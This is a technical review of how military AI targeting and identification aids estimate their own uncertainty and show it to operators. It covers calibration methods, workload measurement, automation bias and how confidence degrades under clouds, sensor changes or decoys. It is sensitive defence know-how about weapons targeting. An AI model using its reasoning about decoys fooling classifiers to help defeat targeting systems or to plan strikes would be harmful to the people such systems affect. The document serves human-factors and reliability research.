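# Showing operators when AI-enabled weapons and sensors may be wrong, without adding to their workload

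## The operator's task, the aid's errors and how both are measured

Armed forces use automated systems, many now built on machine learning, to find objects in sensor data, classify them and suggest what to do about them. Often a person still makes the decision, and the system serves as an aid whose output the operator can accept, reject or investigate further. Combat identification is the military term for deciding whether an object is friendly, hostile, neutral or unknown.

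All such aids make errors, and an operator who knew which outputs to doubt could save attention for those. Displaying the aid's uncertainty could help, whether as a percentage, a blurred outline, a list of reasons or a warning about conditions in which the aid does badly. But the operator has to read this information, sometimes within a few seconds and while watching for other things. Reading it adds to workload, the mental effort a task demands, and an overloaded operator may check less than before. Whether the display helps overall depends a good deal on what the operator is doing, how the aid goes wrong and how researchers measure the result.

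### What the operator sees and can do

The simplest output comes from an interrogator on a rifle. The soldier aims, a laser sends a coded signal, and a radio transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) described the US Army's version, which gave one of two results, "friend" or "unknown". A proposal in Armed Forces Journal would have flashed the same two words in the crosshairs of the scope. The device could not return "hostile", because enemies carry no transponder. "Unknown" therefore covers an enemy, a civilian, and a friend whose transponder is missing, damaged or out of power. A soldier who gets "friend" has a strong reason to hold fire, but one who gets "unknown" still has to identify the target by eye. In Kogler's live-fire experiment, the pop-up targets stayed up for three to four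 seconds.

Aided target recognition is software that marks and labels possible targets in a sensor image or a headset view. *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (Gardony and colleagues, 2022) tested a basic form of it on 41 soldiers in virtual reality. In one condition, a yellow box surrounded a figure in uniform who walked towards a checkpoint among civilians. The box drew attention to the figure but did not show its allegiance, so the participant had to read the camouflage pattern to decide whether to shoot or let the figure pass. The walk took about 16 or 22 seconds, depending on the starting point. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano) discusses later headsets that may add a threat-or-no-threat judgement and an estimate of the algorithm's uncertainty.

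In air defence the operator usually cannot see the object itself. The screen shows a track, a symbol for something the radar has followed over time, labelled with its supposed identity. Course slides on the US Army's Patriot missile system from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) give one officer the job of identifying tracks and deciding to engage, while an assistant fires the missile. The officer's task depends on the system's mode, as Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan explain in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*. In semi-automatic mode nothing launches until the operator approves. In automatic mode, where by their account crews typically left the system, the launch goes ahead unless the operator vetoes it within about 15 seconds. An operator who cannot decide therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but permits a launch in automatic mode. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine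 Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that an interface gives the operator two means of control: monitoring the system, and deactivating or overriding it. A veto button allows the operator to override the system, but it is of little use unless the display gives the operator a reason to press it.

The fourth kind of output is a list of proposed targets, and the best-known current example is the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the think tank CSIS, image-recognition models put yellow boxes around possible targets in drone or satellite video, people validate the labels, and the software ranks the aircraft or other assets that could carry out a strike. Accounts differ on whether it also ranks the targets. CSIS describes a ranking of strike assets only, but Tech Brew reports that a commander receives a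 prioritized list of targets, and Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites officials who credit the system with identifying top-priority targets.

More than one person can accept an entry on such a list, reject it or ask for more intelligence. Defense One (2026) describes a process in which an intelligence directorate builds a database of possible targets along with "no strike" lists, a specialist matches targets with munitions, and a lawyer advises on the consequences. Planners then turn the result into a war plan. A wrong entry is probably easiest to catch in the intelligence directorate, where the underlying imagery is close to hand. The time available is harder to determine than for a rifle or a radar screen. According to CSIS, the system helped strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the 2026 war in Iran. That averages one every 86 seconds, but staff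 work in parallel, so any one of them may have had much longer.

### How the aid goes wrong

An error mode is a recurring way in which an aid fails. Six error modes account for most of these systems' failures. Operators can notice them without help mainly when they have a second, independent view of the object.

| Error mode | What happens | Could an operator notice it unaided? |
|---|---|---|
| Miss | A real target gets no mark | Only by searching the scene or the raw sensor picture; nothing on the display prompts a search |
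| False alarm | A mark appears on something that is not a target | Often in a direct view, seldom on a radar screen |
| Wrong class | The aid finds the object and mislabels it | Sometimes, if its shape, clothing or behaviour contradicts the label |
| Wrong position or swapped track | The mark sits to one side of the object, or two objects cross and exchange labels | An offset, often, once the object is in view; a swap, hardly ever, because both labels look normal |
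| Stale data | The display shows where a unit was, or what a building used to be | Only with a time stamp or a fresh look |
| Object unlike anything in training | The aid assigns it to the nearest class available | Sometimes by eye, not from the label |

A false alarm can be easy to recognize on one display and very hard to recognize on another. In their simulation, Gardony and colleagues gave each civilian a one-in-three chance of being marked with a false box, so that three or four false boxes were in view at any moment, and told the soldiers to ignore them. The soldiers could easily see that the person in the box wore no uniform. Cummings and colleagues describe false alarms on Patriot screens, where "ghost" targets appear when several batteries operate close together. The crew can judge a target only by its symbol, and Cummings and colleagues judge 15 seconds too short to both deal with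 ghosts and tell friend from foe.

Graybeal, an engineering psychologist who worked at a US Army research centre, had soldiers search scenes using cues that pointed to one side of the real threat by varying angles. The cues helped substantially overall, but their imprecision measurably harmed performance.

Stale data and unfamiliar objects cause errors in particular kinds of system. DVIDS's *Fixes Touted to Combat Friendly Fire Casualties*, an article from the US military's media service, lists systems that depend on periodic position reports from friendly forces. A unit can move between reports while its symbol stays in place. The article also describes systems that compare an object's sound, heat or radio emissions with a library of known signatures. If the library has no entry for the object, the system has no correct match to choose. A trained classifier has a similar problem with a vehicle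 that was not in its training images, and may still assign high confidence to the wrong class.

### Scoring detection and scoring advice

Researchers describe both the aid's performance and the operator's in the terms of signal detection theory. Take "hostile" as the signal. Calling a hostile object hostile is a hit, and failing to do so is a miss. Calling a harmless object hostile is a false alarm, and leaving it alone is a correct rejection. (The choice of signal matters. For the rifle interrogator the signal is "friend", so a friendly soldier with a dead transponder counts as a miss by the device, and becomes a false alarm by the shooter if the shooter takes "unknown" to mean "enemy".)

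Two numbers summarise the pattern. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well a person or aid tells the two kinds of object apart. Response bias, written c, is the leaning towards one answer regardless of the evidence. With z as the function that converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

In Gardony and colleagues' experiment, for example, half the approaching soldiers were enemies. Participants misjudged 15% of the enemies and 31% of the friends, which means a hit rate of 85% and a false alarm rate of 31%. That gives a d′ of about 1.5 and a c of about −0.27. The negative c means that participants leaned towards answering "enemy", and they called 58% of the figures enemies although only half were. The d′ and c values are rough because they average over clear camouflage patterns and patterns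 so mixed that participants did no better than chance.

Studies of advice use the same terms for different measures. Their hit rate is how often operators accept correct advice, and their correct rejection rate is how often operators reject wrong advice. Suppose an aid labels an incoming missile harmless, and the operator overrules it and reports a threat. A detection study would count this as a hit, because the operator found the threat, but an advice study would count it as a correct rejection, because the operator rejected wrong advice. Response bias means a tendency to answer "hostile" in detection studies and a tendency to agree with the aid in advice studies. Hit rates from the two kinds of study are not comparable, but it is easy to compare them by mistake.

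An operator who accepts all advice has a perfect hit rate and a correct rejection rate of zero. This is the extreme case of automation bias, which covers both following wrong advice and failing to act because the aid gave no alert. Armed Forces Journal reports that in 2004 the US Army's chief of air defence artillery worried about "unwarranted trust in automation" among Patriot crews. The opposite fault is disuse, or rejecting correct advice, which some authors call algorithm aversion. Kogler, summarising research by Parasuraman and Riley, says disuse typically appears when a technology is new or has not performed as people expected.

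If a warning makes operators more suspicious of everything the aid produces, they will accept less wrong advice but also reject more right advice. Their bias, or general willingness to accept advice, has changed without any improvement in their sensitivity, which is their ability to tell good advice from bad. To show that an uncertainty display improves sensitivity, a study must report both how often operators accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice.

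Researchers can score advice only if they know when it was wrong, which is one reason most experiments on these questions used simulated aids whose error rates the experimenters set. Kogler's interrogator was a switch on the rifle and a headset that gave preset answers. Gardony and colleagues used a game engine to draw the boxes and deliberately jitter them. Many studies also recruited students instead of trained operators. A simulated aid often errs more or less at random, but a real one is likely to err in clusters, such as in fog or among unfamiliar types of vehicle, and an experienced crew might learn to expect errors in those conditions. Laboratory results are therefore better evidence of how people respond to a given display than of how often a fielded aid and its crew would err together.

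### Why "95% accurate" misleads

Suppose that 1% of the tracks on a screen are hostile, and that the aid flags 95% of the hostile tracks and 5% of the harmless ones. By the measures above, this is a very good aid, with a d′ of 3.3 and no response bias. Out of 10,000 tracks, 100 are hostile, and the aid flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 harmless tracks. The operator therefore sees 590 flags, of which 95, or about 16%, are right.

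In general, if p is the share of objects that are hostile, H the hit rate and F the false alarm rate:

share of flags that are right = pH / [pH + (1 − p)F]

This aid is "95% accurate" because it classifies 9,500 of the 10,000 tracks correctly. But an operator who sees a flag needs to know how often flags are right, which is roughly one time in six. An operator who takes "95% accurate" to mean that a flag is 95% likely to be right will be badly overconfident. Nor is 95% accuracy much of a recommendation, because an aid that never flagged anything would score 99%. Only five of the 9,410 unflagged tracks are hostile, so this operator should trust the aid far more when it leaves a track unflagged than when it flags one.

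The share of flags that are right depends heavily on p, the share of tracks that are hostile. If 10% of tracks were hostile, 68% of the flags would be right, and if half were hostile, 95% would be. If only 1% were hostile, the designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to just under 1% to make even half the flags right.

The chance that an "unknown" result is a threat depends on the mix of friends and threats present as well as on the device's reliability. Each scenario in Kogler's experiment had ten threat targets and five friendly ones. At the setting labelled 60% reliable, the simulator recognised three of the five friends and returned "unknown" for the other two and for all ten threats, so 10 of the 12 "unknown" results, or 83%, were threats. If the same device, still 60% reliable, were used where 90 of every 100 people were friendly soldiers and ten were enemies, the soldier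 would hear "unknown" for 36 friends and ten enemies, and only 22% of those results would be threats.

A display might give the operator at least two different measures. Overall reliability is a single figure for the share of cases in which the aid is right. Case-by-case confidence is the aid's estimate of its chance of being right about a particular object. Case-by-case confidence is closer to what the operator needs, provided the calculation accounts for how rare hostile objects are where the aid is working.

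### Measuring workload

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index, in which people rate a task on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), performance, effort and frustration. Gardony and colleagues had soldiers fill it in after each block of 24 trials. Only frustration differed, at 45 with a soft glowing highlight and 36 with no aid. Several soldiers also reported eye discomfort from the highlight, which may have seemed to flicker, so the higher score may reflect discomfort more than mental effort. A single rating for 24 trials also combines easy and difficult moments, so it is poorly suited to measuring workload in the few seconds after a doubtful label appears.

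Some experimenters instead ask for a single rating after every trial. This links the reported effort to a particular display, but it interrupts the work, and one number cannot separate time pressure from difficulty or annoyance. Self-reports also have a more general weakness. Cummings and colleagues note that people's ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what is going on around them) reflect how they judge more than how aware they are, and ratings of effort may well have the same problem.

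Eye tracking records where people look, how soon and for how long, without relying on self-report. Some studies also measure pupil size, which tends to increase with effort but also in dim light. Eye tracking can miss what people notice in their peripheral vision. In the simulation by Gardony and colleagues, soldiers had to report a civilian who sometimes appeared in a nearby window. They looked directly at the civilian 58% of the time, but when they didn't, they still reported the civilian in 72% of cases. A long look could mean either careful inspection or confusion. Cummings and colleagues add that bodily measures in general are noisy and vary greatly between people.

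Reporting the civilian in the window was a second task that measured workload, since performance on it should fall as the main task uses up attention. The soldiers reported 87.5% of the civilians, which left little room for any display to show a difference. Gardony and colleagues attribute this high rate to their design, which had only four windows and a figure that kept moving and appeared on about 80% of trials, so the soldiers could plan for it. A second task this easy gives only weak evidence that a display does not overload operators. But a harder task would itself make up a sizeable part of the workload it is meant to measure.

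Decision time is the easiest measure to collect and probably the easiest to misread. Kogler timed the first shot after a threat target appeared, and Gardony and colleagues recorded how close the approaching figure had come when the soldier decided. A slower decision can mean that the operator struggled with the display or that the display prompted a worthwhile check, while a fast one can mean that the task was easy or that nobody checked. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) relays reporter Katrina Manson's account of an army targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as proposed targets came up. His decision times would have looked excellent, although he had little view of why the software had picked those targets.

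## How a system estimates its own errors, and when the estimate is wrong

A display can show how likely a label is to be wrong only if some part of the system has estimated this. Most machine-learning classifiers produce the estimate in the same calculation as the label, so conditions that make the label wrong often make the estimate wrong too. Test records, tracking filters, time stamps and second sensors provide other estimates, which can cover errors that the classifier's estimate misses.

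### From raw scores to a percentage

A neural-network classifier assigns a raw score, called a logit, to each class in its training data. A function called softmax then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one. With z_k as the logit for class k:

p_k = e^(z_k) / Σ_j e^(z_j)

Suppose a three-class classifier gives an image logits of 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus". Softmax converts these to probabilities of about 84%, 11% and 4%, and a simple display would show "tank, 84%".

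At this stage nobody has compared the 84% with how often such labels are right, and such figures are usually too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) traces part of the problem to training, which adjusts the network to put as much probability as possible on the correct class. Once a large network classifies almost all of its training images correctly, further training can improve its training score by pushing the probabilities closer to 100%. In one network, the extra training cut errors on new images from 29% to 27% but made the probabilities less accurate.

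The usual correction is temperature scaling. The designer divides every logit by a single number T, chosen so that the percentages fit a set of labelled images kept out of training. If T is 2, the example becomes 63% tank, 23% truck and 14% bus. The label is still "tank", so the aid is as accurate as before, but its percentages match that accuracy more closely. With only two classes, the percentages are no better at picking out the wrong labels, because the correction leaves the ranking of labels from least to most confident unchanged.

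The correction also depends on the mix of classes in the held-out images. If hostile objects are much rarer in the field than in those images, a stated 95% for "hostile" will be far too high, for the same reason that most flags from the "95% accurate" aid were wrong. A designer who knows the proportion in the field can adjust for it, but in combat that proportion is often a guess.

### Checking the percentage against results

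A classifier is well calibrated if, among all the labels to which it gives 80% confidence, 80% are right. The most common summary of how far it falls short is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the labels into confidence bins, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

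Here n_b is the number of labels in bin b and N is the total. An invented aid that has labelled 200 objects might produce these results:

| Confidence bin | Labels | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 50 | 60% | 29 | 58% | 2 points |
| 70–90% | 50 | 80% | 35 | 70% | 10 points |
| 90–100% | 100 | 96% | 84 | 84% | 12 points |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 9 percentage points. Two-thirds of it comes from the top bin, where an operator is least likely to check. An operator who accepted all 100 labels in that bin would expect about four errors but let through 16.

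Guo and colleagues found an ECE between 4 and 10 points for most of the networks they tested. Temperature scaling is a simple method, but it worked very well. For example, it cut the ECE from 16.5 points to 1.3 for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 classes.

A low ECE does not guarantee a useful percentage. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that a classifier can be perfectly calibrated by giving the same probabilities for every input. In the table, 74% of the aid's labels were correct. If the aid had displayed "74%" next to every label, its ECE would have been zero, but the operator would not have known which labels to check.

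Researchers therefore also measure how well an uncertainty score separates right labels from wrong ones, usually with the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). This is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong label has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 100% means perfect separation, and 50% means the score is no better than a coin toss. Below 50%, wrong labels tend to have lower uncertainty scores than right ones.

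### Noisy data and missing knowledge

A confidence of 60% can have two causes. A distant vehicle may cover so few pixels that a tank and a truck look the same. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. A closer look or a better sensor can resolve it, but more training cannot. Alternatively, the image may be sharp but show a vehicle unlike any in the training images. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. More training examples would reduce it, but without them the aid may keep naming the wrong class even with a better picture.

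The softmax percentage doesn't distinguish between the two, and it may not drop for an unfamiliar object, because softmax must divide 100% among the classes it has. Ovadia and colleagues trained classifiers on handwritten digits and then gave them images of letters. Most of the methods they tested still named a digit with high confidence.

One remedy is an ensemble, in which designers train several networks from different random starting points and average their predictions. The networks tend to disagree when the training images don't settle the answer, and averaging then lowers the confidence. Ovadia and colleagues found that five networks gave most of the benefit, with about five times the computation. But the networks usually learn from the same images, so they can all give the same wrong answer. Monte Carlo dropout, an approximation that takes less computation, runs one network several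 times with random parts switched off and measures how much its answers vary.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs can instead use features, the long list of numbers into which the network converts an image. It measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, tried this on satellite radar images of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels. They removed one ship type from training, tested the classifier on all three, and recorded how well each uncertainty score picked out the missing type. These are the AUROC values for three of their scores on two image collections:

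| Image collection and missing type | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Distance to nearest class average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FUSARShip, cargo | 63% | 52% | 60% |
| FUSARShip, fishing | 42% | 49% | 66% |
| FUSARShip, tanker | 43% | 50% | 88% |
| OpenSARShip, cargo | 46% | 50% | 58% |
| OpenSARShip, fishing | 75% | 52% | 83% |
| OpenSARShip, tanker | 58% | 52% | 48% |

Distance did best in four of the six tests, but its results varied greatly. It picked out tankers well in one collection but not in the other, probably because tankers there resembled a known type too closely. Dropout performed close to chance throughout, which Awais and colleagues had expected because they applied it only to the last few layers of the network. All these figures are optimistic, because each is the best result among six networks.

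Distance also did little to reveal ordinary mistakes. When all three ship types were in the training data, its AUROC for finding wrong labels ranged from 42% to 57%. A system that needs to flag both confusing images and unfamiliar objects therefore needs at least two scores. Flagging both is still largely a research goal in radar target recognition. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, lists uncertainty estimates and the detection of unfamiliar inputs as future work.

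### Prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a list of possible classes, called a prediction set, so that the display might read "tank or truck" instead of "tank, 63%". The designer first chooses a tolerable error rate α, say 10%. The method then has four steps:

1. Take n labelled examples that played no part in training, say 99.
2. Give each one a misfit score, which is one minus the probability that the classifier assigned to the true class.
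3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. Here that is the 90th. Call it q.
4. For each new object, list every class with a probability of at least 1 − q.

If q came out at 0.80, the list would contain every class with a probability of at least 20%. For the image with probabilities of 63%, 23% and 14%, it would be "tank or truck". The method guarantees that:

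P(the true class is on the list) ≥ 1 − α

If the new object comes from the same source as the 99 examples, its misfit score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. In 90 of those places the score is no larger than q, so the true class is on the list. This holds even if the classifier is poorly calibrated or inaccurate, although a poor classifier produces longer lists.

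The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the assumption that swapping the new object with an earlier example would not change the statistics. A new sensor, different weather or new enemy equipment can violate this assumption. The guarantee also does not cover an object that belongs to none of the classes, because the list cannot contain its true class.

Even when the assumption holds, 90% is an average over all objects. If nine out of ten objects are neutral, the aid can reach 90% by covering 95% of the neutral objects and only 45% of the hostile ones. Designers can prevent this by calibrating each class separately, but they then need enough labelled examples of the rare hostile class. Experiments are still needed to find out whether people use such lists well, because the guarantee does not establish that.

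### How calibration decays when conditions change

Temperature scaling and conformal prediction both assume that conditions in the field resemble those in testing. Ovadia and colleagues measured what happens when they don't by distorting photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each. On a benchmark with ten classes, the median expected calibration error (ECE) across the 80 combinations was 12.7 points for an uncorrected network, 4.9 after temperature scaling and 3.7 for an ensemble. Temperature scaling had looked excellent on the undistorted photographs, but for the worst quarter of the distortions, ECE was at least 28.8 points for the uncorrected network, 18.0 after temperature scaling and 11.0 for the ensemble.

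Artificial distortions may not behave like real changes. For *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) therefore trained 420 models on eight tasks with mostly natural shifts, such as a different medical scanner or a new location. For single models, the most reliable fix was to add a small number of unrelated pictures to the held-out set used for calibration. Pictures of textures improved calibration under shift even for medical scans. The best results overall came from ensembles of networks first trained on very large image collections. Improving calibration under shift often worsened it in the original conditions, so a designer may have to choose which conditions matter more.

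The closest published evidence to military sensing comes from satellite and aerial images. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, 15 of them pretrained, each with a simple classifier on top. It added synthetic cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% under full cover. Confidence did not fall nearly as fast. Expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the gap between confidence and accuracy, averaged under 4 points on clean images but exceeded 20 points for all but one encoder at the middle level of cloud.

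Temperature scaling fitted on 400 clean images did not help. For the encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, expected calibration error at the middle level of cloud averaged 40.0 points before scaling and 40.3 after. A Gaussian process classifier roughly halved the error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Lehmann and colleagues also let the classifiers set aside the 10% of images on which they were least confident, as an aid might refer doubtful cases to an operator. On clean images this raised accuracy on the rest, but the gain shrank to nothing as the distortions grew stronger. In those conditions, an operator who checked only low-confidence labels would do no better than one who checked labels at random. How the encoders ranked by calibration on clean images had almost no relation to how they ranked under cloud (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean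 the same order). A trial in clear weather would therefore be a very poor guide to which product has the most trustworthy confidence percentages in bad weather.

The two studies seem to disagree about large pretrained networks, but they made different comparisons. Roschewitz and colleagues retrained pretrained networks for each task and found them better calibrated under shift than networks trained from scratch. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites earlier work that points the same way. Lehmann and colleagues left the encoders unchanged and compared two kinds of pretraining. They found that encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images became more overconfident than those pretrained on everyday photographs. The lighter synthetic distortions are more worrying than the heavier ones, because an operator could see that a fully clouded image was useless but might still trust the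 label on a lightly distorted one.

A change of sensor can do as much damage as bad weather. Awais and colleagues trained classifiers on one satellite's images, which had a resolution of about 20 metres, and tested them on another's, with a resolution of about 1.5 metres. One classifier labelled almost every ship a cargo ship. It got 64% right because about 64% of the ships were cargo ships, but it identified none of the tankers and only 0.3% of the fishing vessels. The distance score was no better than chance at finding the wrong labels, with an AUROC of 45%. When the researchers trained on the second satellite's images and tested on the first's, the same score with the same encoder reached an AUROC of 76%.

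### Confidence stated by language models

Large language models, which can summarise reports or draft recommendations, produce confidence figures differently. A model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but that probability describes the wording of the answer more directly than its truth. If a user asks how sure it is, the model generates a figure the same way it generates any other text. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) argues that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often their own answers are right. The paper advocates a rival kind of model, but the measurements broadly support this claim.

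*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the most recent broad test, asked 15 leading models to state their confidence. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several reasonably accurate models scored worse than a baseline that answered at random and stated its true chance of being right. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time but always states 100% would have a Brier score of 0.30, while someone who answers yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin and always states 50% would score 0.25.

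Small language models, of the size that might run on a vehicle or a portable computer, can be much worse at stating how likely they are to be right. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not they were correct. The spread of the model's word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than the stated percentage did. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an internal signal of accuracy that the stated figure does not match, and reduces the error by steering the output towards that signal. Both methods need access to the model's internal calculations, which suppliers of commercial models often withhold.

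Designers can also correct a language model's stated confidence after the model produces it, using temperature scaling or a conformal procedure, but they need held-out questions that resemble those in the field. Without this correction, "85%" from a language model doesn't mean the same thing as "85%" from a calibrated image classifier, and showing both in the same format encourages the operator to treat them as equal.

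### Estimates that do not come from the model

Several other estimates need no access to the classifier, and some reveal error modes that its confidence cannot.

| Estimate | Error modes it can reveal | When it falsely reassures |
|---|---|---|
| Measured error rates by condition | Misses, false alarms and wrong classes that are common in that condition | Conditions or equipment have changed since the test |
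| Position uncertainty of a track | Wrong position; risk of swapped tracks | The tracks have already swapped and moved apart |
| Age of the data | Stale data | The time stamp records an edit, not an observation |
| Disagreement between sensors | Misses, false alarms and wrong classes | Both sensors err for the same reason |

Testers can run an aid against known objects and record its errors by range, weather, sensor and object class. This breakdown often matters more than the overall error rate. The best classifier tested by Awais and colleagues correctly identified 76% of the ships in one collection, including 86% of cargo ships but only 53% of fishing vessels. Measured error rates can also include objects the aid failed to mark, whereas label confidence cannot, because those objects have no label.

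Getting enough data is difficult. Four range bands, four kinds of weather, three sensors and ten object classes make 480 combinations. If testers try one combination 20 times and see no errors, its true error rate could still be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Testers will probably have to merge conditions, and the merged figure may hide the condition in which the aid does worst. Measured rates also describe groups of cases, so an operator can learn from them that fog doubles the misses, but not which label is wrong.

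For a moving object, tracking software combines each new measurement with a prediction from past movement, and calculates how uncertain the position is. Between measurements the uncertainty grows. In the simplest case, with σ₀ as the initial uncertainty in position and σ_v as the uncertainty in speed, it is after t seconds:

σ(t) = √(σ₀² + (σ_v × t)²)

If the position is uncertain by 50 metres and the speed by 10 metres per second, the position uncertainty grows to about 206 metres after 20 seconds without a measurement. When two aircraft are 300 metres apart, a display could warn that their labels may have been swapped by the next update. It has to keep that warning after the aircraft separate, because fresh measurements will make both positions precise again and a wrong label will look as certain as a correct one.

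The age of the data is simple to show, but how much it matters depends on how fast things change. A vehicle that moves at 40 kilometres an hour and reports every five minutes can be more than three kilometres from its symbol. A building does not move, but its use can change, and no formula gives the probability that it has. The date on a database entry can also mislead if it shows when someone last edited the record rather than when someone last looked at the building.

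Disagreement between sensors is a useful sign of error when their errors are independent. Suppose two sensors each decide between "vehicle" and "no vehicle", and each is wrong 10% of the time. They will disagree in 18% of cases, and in each of these one of them is wrong. When they agree, they are wrong only about 1% of the time. If half of each sensor's errors have a common cause, such as terrain that hides the object from both, they are wrong about 6% of the time when they agree. Two classifiers trained on the same images are likely to share errors, even if the display shows them as separate sources.

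Deception can make almost all of these figures look reassuring when the system is wrong. If a decoy closely resembles a class in the training data, the classifier will give that class a high confidence score, and the distance detector will not flag the image because it is typical of the class. A second sensor helps only if the decoy differs from the real object in something that sensor measures.

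Confidence can also stay misleadingly high when a database is out of date. A classifier may be correct, and justifiably 97% confident, that an image shows a particular building, while the database entry listing that building as a headquarters is years out of date. The 97% applies only to the identification of the building, not to who uses it now. If the software combines the 97% and the database entry into a single score for the target, the operator cannot see that nobody has checked the entry, which is the more doubtful of the two. A recent observation of who is using the site would be better evidence than a more refined classifier score.

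## What theories of decision and attention predict

An accurate estimate of uncertainty helps only if it leads the operator to make a better decision. Signal detection theory describes how an ideal operator would use the estimate. Theories of attention explain why a busy operator may use it differently, and may even make worse decisions than with no estimate.

### Where an ideal operator draws the line

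Suppose an operator must call each object hostile or harmless, using evidence such as its shape or speed. The evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable it would be from a hostile object than from a harmless one. An ideal operator answers "hostile" when this ratio exceeds a cutoff, β*. With p as the share of objects that are hostile, and each cost measured against a correct decision:

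β* = [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

Statisticians have proved that rules of this kind give the lowest average cost, as *A Framework for Characterization of Optimal Decision Rules in Hypothesis-Testing Problems* explains. The cutoff also translates into the response bias c:

c* = ln(β*) / d′

If 10% of objects are hostile and a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, β* is 9. An operator with a d′ of 2 should then adopt a c of 1.10, which is so cautious that they would miss 54% of the hostile objects. This still minimizes total errors because harmless objects are so common. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, β* falls to 1 and the operator should have no bias. A display cannot determine how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, because commanders in effect set that through the rules of engagement.

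An aid's message changes the odds that the object is hostile:

odds after the message = odds before × P(message if hostile) / P(message if harmless)

For the "95% accurate" aid described earlier, a flag multiplies the odds that an object is hostile by 19 (95% divided by 5%), and no flag divides them by 19. With 10% of objects hostile, a flag raises the odds from 1:9 to 19:9. Our operator with a d′ of 2 should move c from 1.10 to −0.37 if the aid flags the object, and to 2.57 if it doesn't. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the operator alone would misjudge about 7% of objects and the aid alone about 5%. Together they would misjudge about 2.5%, provided their errors are independent.

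Showing confidence therefore helps the operator, who must otherwise use the same cutoff for every flag. If one flag shows a calibrated 60% and another 95%, the ideal values of c are −0.20 and −1.47, so the operator should overrule the 95% flag only on very strong contrary evidence. This works only if the operator uses the percentage in place of the base rate. An operator who thinks "95%, but hostile objects are rare here" counts the base rate twice if the aid has already allowed for it.

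### Combining two judges

When an aid reports how strong its evidence is, an ideal operator can average that with their own evidence and give more weight to the better judge. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe this model along with several less efficient strategies. For two judges with independent errors, the best possible result is:

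d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

If a person has a d′ of 1.5 and an aid has a d′ of 2.0, the team's d′ is √(2.25 + 4) = 2.5. The table compares this with other ways of using the same aid, assuming that half the objects are hostile and neither the person nor the aid is biased.

| How the operator uses the aid | Team d′ | Decisions that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 1.5 | 77% |
| Settles each disagreement by tossing a coin | 1.7 | 81% |
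| Defers to it at random, as often as it is right (84% of the time) | 1.9 | 83% |
| Always accepts its answer | 2.0 | 84% |
| Hears only yes or no, and shifts the cutoff ideally | 2.3 | 87% |
| Sees its graded evidence, and weights both judges ideally | 2.5 | 89% |

The yes-or-no row follows a method in *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*. Graded evidence adds only about two percentage points to that row, so even in theory, showing confidence helps only modestly if the operator already makes ideal use of a yes-or-no answer. Few people do, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants came closest to the two least efficient strategies modelled in the study. Operators' use of aids could therefore improve much more than the last two rows suggest, but it isn't obvious that showing a confidence percentage would bring about that improvement.

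The weights do not have to be exact. An operator who gave their own judgment and the aid's output equal weight here would reach a d′ of 2.47, almost the ideal. But if the operator's d′ were 0.5 and the aid's 2.5, equal weighting would give 2.1, which is worse than the aid alone.

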